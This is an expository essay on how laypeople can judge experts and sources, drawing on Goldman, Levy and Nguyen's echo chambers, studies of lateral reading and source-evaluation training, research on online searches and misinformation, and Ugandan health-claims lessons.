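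Credentials raise the same problem, because they record other experts' agreement. Examiners pass candidates who have mastered what the examiners consider fundamental, so a diploma in astrology shows that other astrologers judged the holder competent in astrology.

Evidence of bias is often easier to find. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs. In that study, 38% of the reports funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies, though companies may also have chosen to study their most promising drugs. Such evidence doesn't help if both experts have something to gain, or if a whole field shares a bias. For example, researchers competing for grants may all exaggerate how strong their evidence is, and outsiders will have trouble noticing.

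Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of whom to trust. Few people today could work out whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether an expert's prediction was right. A car owner can tell that the engine starts again even if she didn't understand the mechanic's explanation. Once novices have identified some experts by their results, they can reasonably trust the people those experts train or recommend.

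Luck can produce a good record too. A mechanic guessing among 50 possible faults has a 1 in 125,000 chance of being right three times running, but someone guessing the answers to ten yes-or-no questions has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting them all right. If 1,000 people guess, there is a 62% chance that at least one will have a perfect record, and that record will attract attention. Often there is no record to consult, as when a juror can't look up how often each expert witness has been right.

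Goldman calls his conclusion mixed. Levy is more pessimistic, and thinks people can use these criteria only to extend trust they already have. For example, patients can ask a family doctor they trust to recommend a surgeon, but the recommendation may be bad if that doctor is a quack. Levy seems right about credentials and agreement, but his argument is less convincing for track records, because a quack's patients can sometimes see that they aren't getting better.

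### When only an expert can recognise an expert

Some fields produce no results that an outsider can judge. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls a field a *cognitive island* if novices have no test for expertise in it and it has no links to another field where they do have one.

Axe-throwing is not what Nguyen calls an island, because anyone can see whether the axe hit the target. Particle physics isn't one either. Hardly anybody can follow it, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and everyone can see that reactors work. Nguyen thinks the most likely islands are morality and the arts. A newcomer to free jazz can't tell a brilliant performance from a bad one, and no field whose results the newcomer can check depends on jazz critics being right.

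The philosopher Michael Cholbi has argued that moral experts are useless because the people who need them can't identify them, and the people who can identify them don't need them. Nguyen replies that most people are somewhere between these two groups. Suppose a friend keeps pointing out details in a painting that you had missed, and each time you see at once that they matter. Your own limited ability is enough to give you good reason to think that he sees more than you do.

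But this method also works for people who start with bad judgement. A racist may meet a more articulate racist who explains his feelings better than he can. He will feel that he is learning from a superior mind, and by his own standards he is. Nguyen calls the result a *runaway echo chamber*, in which people's errors lead them to advisers who make the errors worse.

This is troubling because people can be caught in an echo chamber without being lazy or dishonest. Nguyen grants that people who scrutinise unwelcome arguments too harshly might, once they know they do this, learn to be equally hard on their own side. He sees no similarly simple cure for the echo chamber, because the racist could examine every adviser with equal care and still choose the wrong one. If so, learning about confirmation bias wouldn't be enough to get him out.

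Nguyen admits that perfect islands may not exist, and his argument is weaker for fields that outsiders can partly check. Even on moral questions, outsiders can notice when an adviser contradicts himself. Other fields become islands for a while. Before the mortgage crash, people outside high finance found it very hard to check the experts' claims, and the crash itself, a test everyone could understand, came too late.

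### How fact-checkers read a website

On the internet, people have to quickly judge sources they have never heard of. Wineburg and McGrew (2017), in *Lateral Reading*, watched 45 people do this: 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 historians with doctorates and 25 first-year students at Stanford. Participants could click on anything and search anywhere, and they thought aloud as they worked.

In one task, they compared articles about bullying from two organisations of American children's doctors. The American Academy of Pediatrics has 64,000 members and publishes the field's leading journal. The American College of Pediatricians has perhaps 200 to 500 members and broke away in 2002 because it opposed adoption by same-sex couples. Its website has an official-looking logo, and its article on bullying comes with an abstract and references.

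One fact-checker looked at the College's page for eight seconds, then searched for the organisation's name and read about the split on Wikipedia. When he returned to the article, which said that schools should not single out any group in their efforts against bullying, he now took this to be partly about gay pupils. He said he would never have known that from the article alone.

*Lateral reading* means leaving a page to see what others say about its source. The name comes from the row of new tabs that fact-checkers open across the top of the screen. Most of the historians and students read "vertically", staying on the site and studying it closely. Seven of the ten historians commented on the College's references, and several said these made them trust it more. Half of the historians wouldn't say which organisation was more reliable, and 60% of the students chose the College.

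Another task used a website that argued against raising the minimum wage. The site described its sponsor as a non-profit research institute, but a public relations firm working for restaurants and hotels had set up both the site and the institute.

| | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for judging the College (out of 2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Average score for judging the Academy (out of 2) | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
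| Found the firm behind the wage site | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Average time to find it, among those who did | 3 min 25 s | 6 min | 6 min 59 s |

The fact-checkers were doing what they do at work, so it isn't surprising that they did best. The historians also judge documents for a living, yet only two of them read the way the fact-checkers did. One historian tried to leave the wage site but searched for its name so clumsily that she got a page of results written by the organisation she was investigating. This fits the view that good judgement comes from practice at a particular task and may not carry over even to a task that seems much like it.

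The scores also measure only whether people identified the source. A public relations firm can be right about wages in Denmark, and one would have to look at the evidence to find out. The fact-checkers trusted Wikipedia and the *New York Times* for information about the sites. Someone who distrusts those sources could use the same technique and reach the opposite conclusion, which is Levy's objection again.

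### Teaching people to check sources

Wineburg's team then tested lessons in lateral reading in Lincoln, Nebraska. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Education, the trial ran in the spring of 2019 in government classes at the district's six high schools. Half the students had the new lessons and half the usual ones. Digital Inquiry Group's *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* reports that groups of students were assigned at random and that those in the trained classes improved significantly at judging online material.

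Wineburg wrote in Education Week (2023) that the lessons nearly doubled students' ability to make wise choices compared with their peers. He also described a Canadian study in which students used techniques like lateral reading six times as often after seven hours of teaching. Such multiples are hard to interpret without knowing the starting point. If 5% of students checked a source before the lessons, a sixfold increase would mean that only 30% did afterwards.

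*Judging a text by its author* (Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner, 2025) combines 64 controlled studies with 17,120 participants in total. The average effect of training was 0.42, with a 95% interval from 0.35 to 0.49. That would put about 66 of every 100 trained people above the untrained average.

The studies taught four overlapping approaches. One, historical thinking, means asking who wrote a document and in what circumstances, then comparing it with other documents. Another, "sourcing", concentrates on the author and their purpose. A third, multiple document literacy, means combining information from conflicting texts.

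| Approach | Number of results | Effect size | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lateral reading | 43 | 0.55 | 0.35 to 0.75 |
| Historical thinking | 30 | 0.42 | 0.31 to 0.52 |
| Sourcing | 101 | 0.41 | 0.30 to 0.51 |
| Multiple document literacy | 72 | 0.35 | 0.24 to 0.45 |

Lateral reading did best, but the intervals overlap and the studies differed in their students and tests, so it may not be the best method. The effect seems to depend about as much on what the tests measured as on the method. It was 0.52 for knowledge about sources and 0.51 for how people searched, but only 0.29 for judging whether a source was credible, which is the skill the lessons are meant to teach. An effect of 0.29 is close to the average for bias training, although the tests are too different for a close comparison.

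Results also varied widely. Fendt and colleagues estimate that the true effect in a new study could be anywhere from −0.33 to 1.17. If the effects follow a bell curve, roughly one in seven would be below zero, so a school can't assume that a given course on sources will help.

Fendt and colleagues think it unlikely that unpublished failures distort the average, and one correction lowered it only to 0.36. But they also estimated that about 16% of all the tests researchers ran would have given a significant result, while 51% of the reported ones did. A gap that large usually means that some disappointing results are missing, so the true average may be lower than 0.36.

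### When searching makes things worse

Whether lateral reading helps depends on what the search turns up. Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, ran five experiments in which people judged recent news articles, some of them false. Those encouraged to search online were more likely to believe the false ones, by 19% in the first experiment. If 30 of every 100 people would otherwise have believed a false article, about 36 would believe it after searching.

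The effect was concentrated among people whose search engines gave them low-quality results. When a false story is new, reliable outlets may not have written about it yet, so a search mostly finds other sites repeating it. Someone who reads the claim on four websites may think four sources have confirmed it, but the sites should count as one source, like Goldman's guru and the followers who repeat his views.

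These findings don't contradict the classroom trials, because the people in the experiments had no training. They also looked up the story, which shows who else is telling it, whereas a fact-checker looks up its publisher, which may have a history even when the story is new. But the experiments show that "look it up" is poor advice by itself.

### Teaching children to question health claims

People can also learn to ask what a claim rests on, whoever makes it. The Informed Health Choices project teaches children to do this with claims about medical treatments. Allen Nsangi and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 120 Ugandan primary schools to get the lessons or not. More than 10,000 pupils took part, most of them aged 10 to 12. In the schools that got the lessons, pupils learned 12 ideas over one term from a comic-style textbook. They learned, for instance, that a treatment isn't better just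 because it is new or expensive, that one person's recovery doesn't show that a treatment works, and that an expert's opinion alone isn't a reliable basis for a claim.

To pass the test, pupils had to answer at least 13 of 24 questions correctly. At the end of term, 69% of the taught pupils passed, compared with 27% of the others. A year later, 80% of the taught pupils and 52% of the others passed. Both groups had improved, but the untaught pupils had improved more, which narrowed the gap from 42 percentage points to about 29. Later trials of similar lessons in secondary schools in Kenya and Rwanda also found that taught pupils were much more likely to pass.

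These are among the best results for any lesson in reasoning, with large samples, random assignment and a long follow-up. But the tests covered the ideas in the lessons, and a child who passes may still accept any treatment her grandmother recommends.

The lesson about experts also needs care, because a child with malaria has little better to rely on than the nurse's advice. The lesson is sound if it teaches her to ask whether anyone has compared people who took the medicine with people who didn't, but it would be harmful if she learned only that nurses can be wrong.

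### Whether choosing a source is independent judgement

Suppose a woman gets a flood warning from a stranger, finds the same warning on the weather service's website and leaves her house. She has weighed the reasons for believing the weather service but no evidence about the river, so she has judged independently whom to trust and deferred to the service on whether the river will flood. Checking a source is therefore a form of independent judgement, but about the source rather than the claim. The Ugandan pupils who ask whether a treatment has had a fair test come closer to judging the claim itself.

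Nguyen (2018), in *Expertise and the fragmentation of intellectual autonomy*, calls the woman's kind of independence indirect, and contrasts it with the servility of people who accept any claim to authority at face value. One advantage of indirect independence is that she would have a reason to trust the weather service less if it kept issuing false alarms, which she wouldn't have if she had simply obeyed it. Nguyen gives the example of nutrition science, which some think a layperson can distrust because its researchers so often condemn their own recent advice. A novice can use that evidence, though not very safely, because researchers also change their minds when they are learning.

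Indirect independence suits questions of fact better than questions of value. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Epistemic Autonomy*, a research project on thinking for oneself, contrasts taking an expert's word that vaccines are safe with taking an expert's word that the community's welfare should come before the individual's. The second seems much worse. It is also riskier if morality is one of Nguyen's islands, because a novice who chose the wrong moral expert might never find out.
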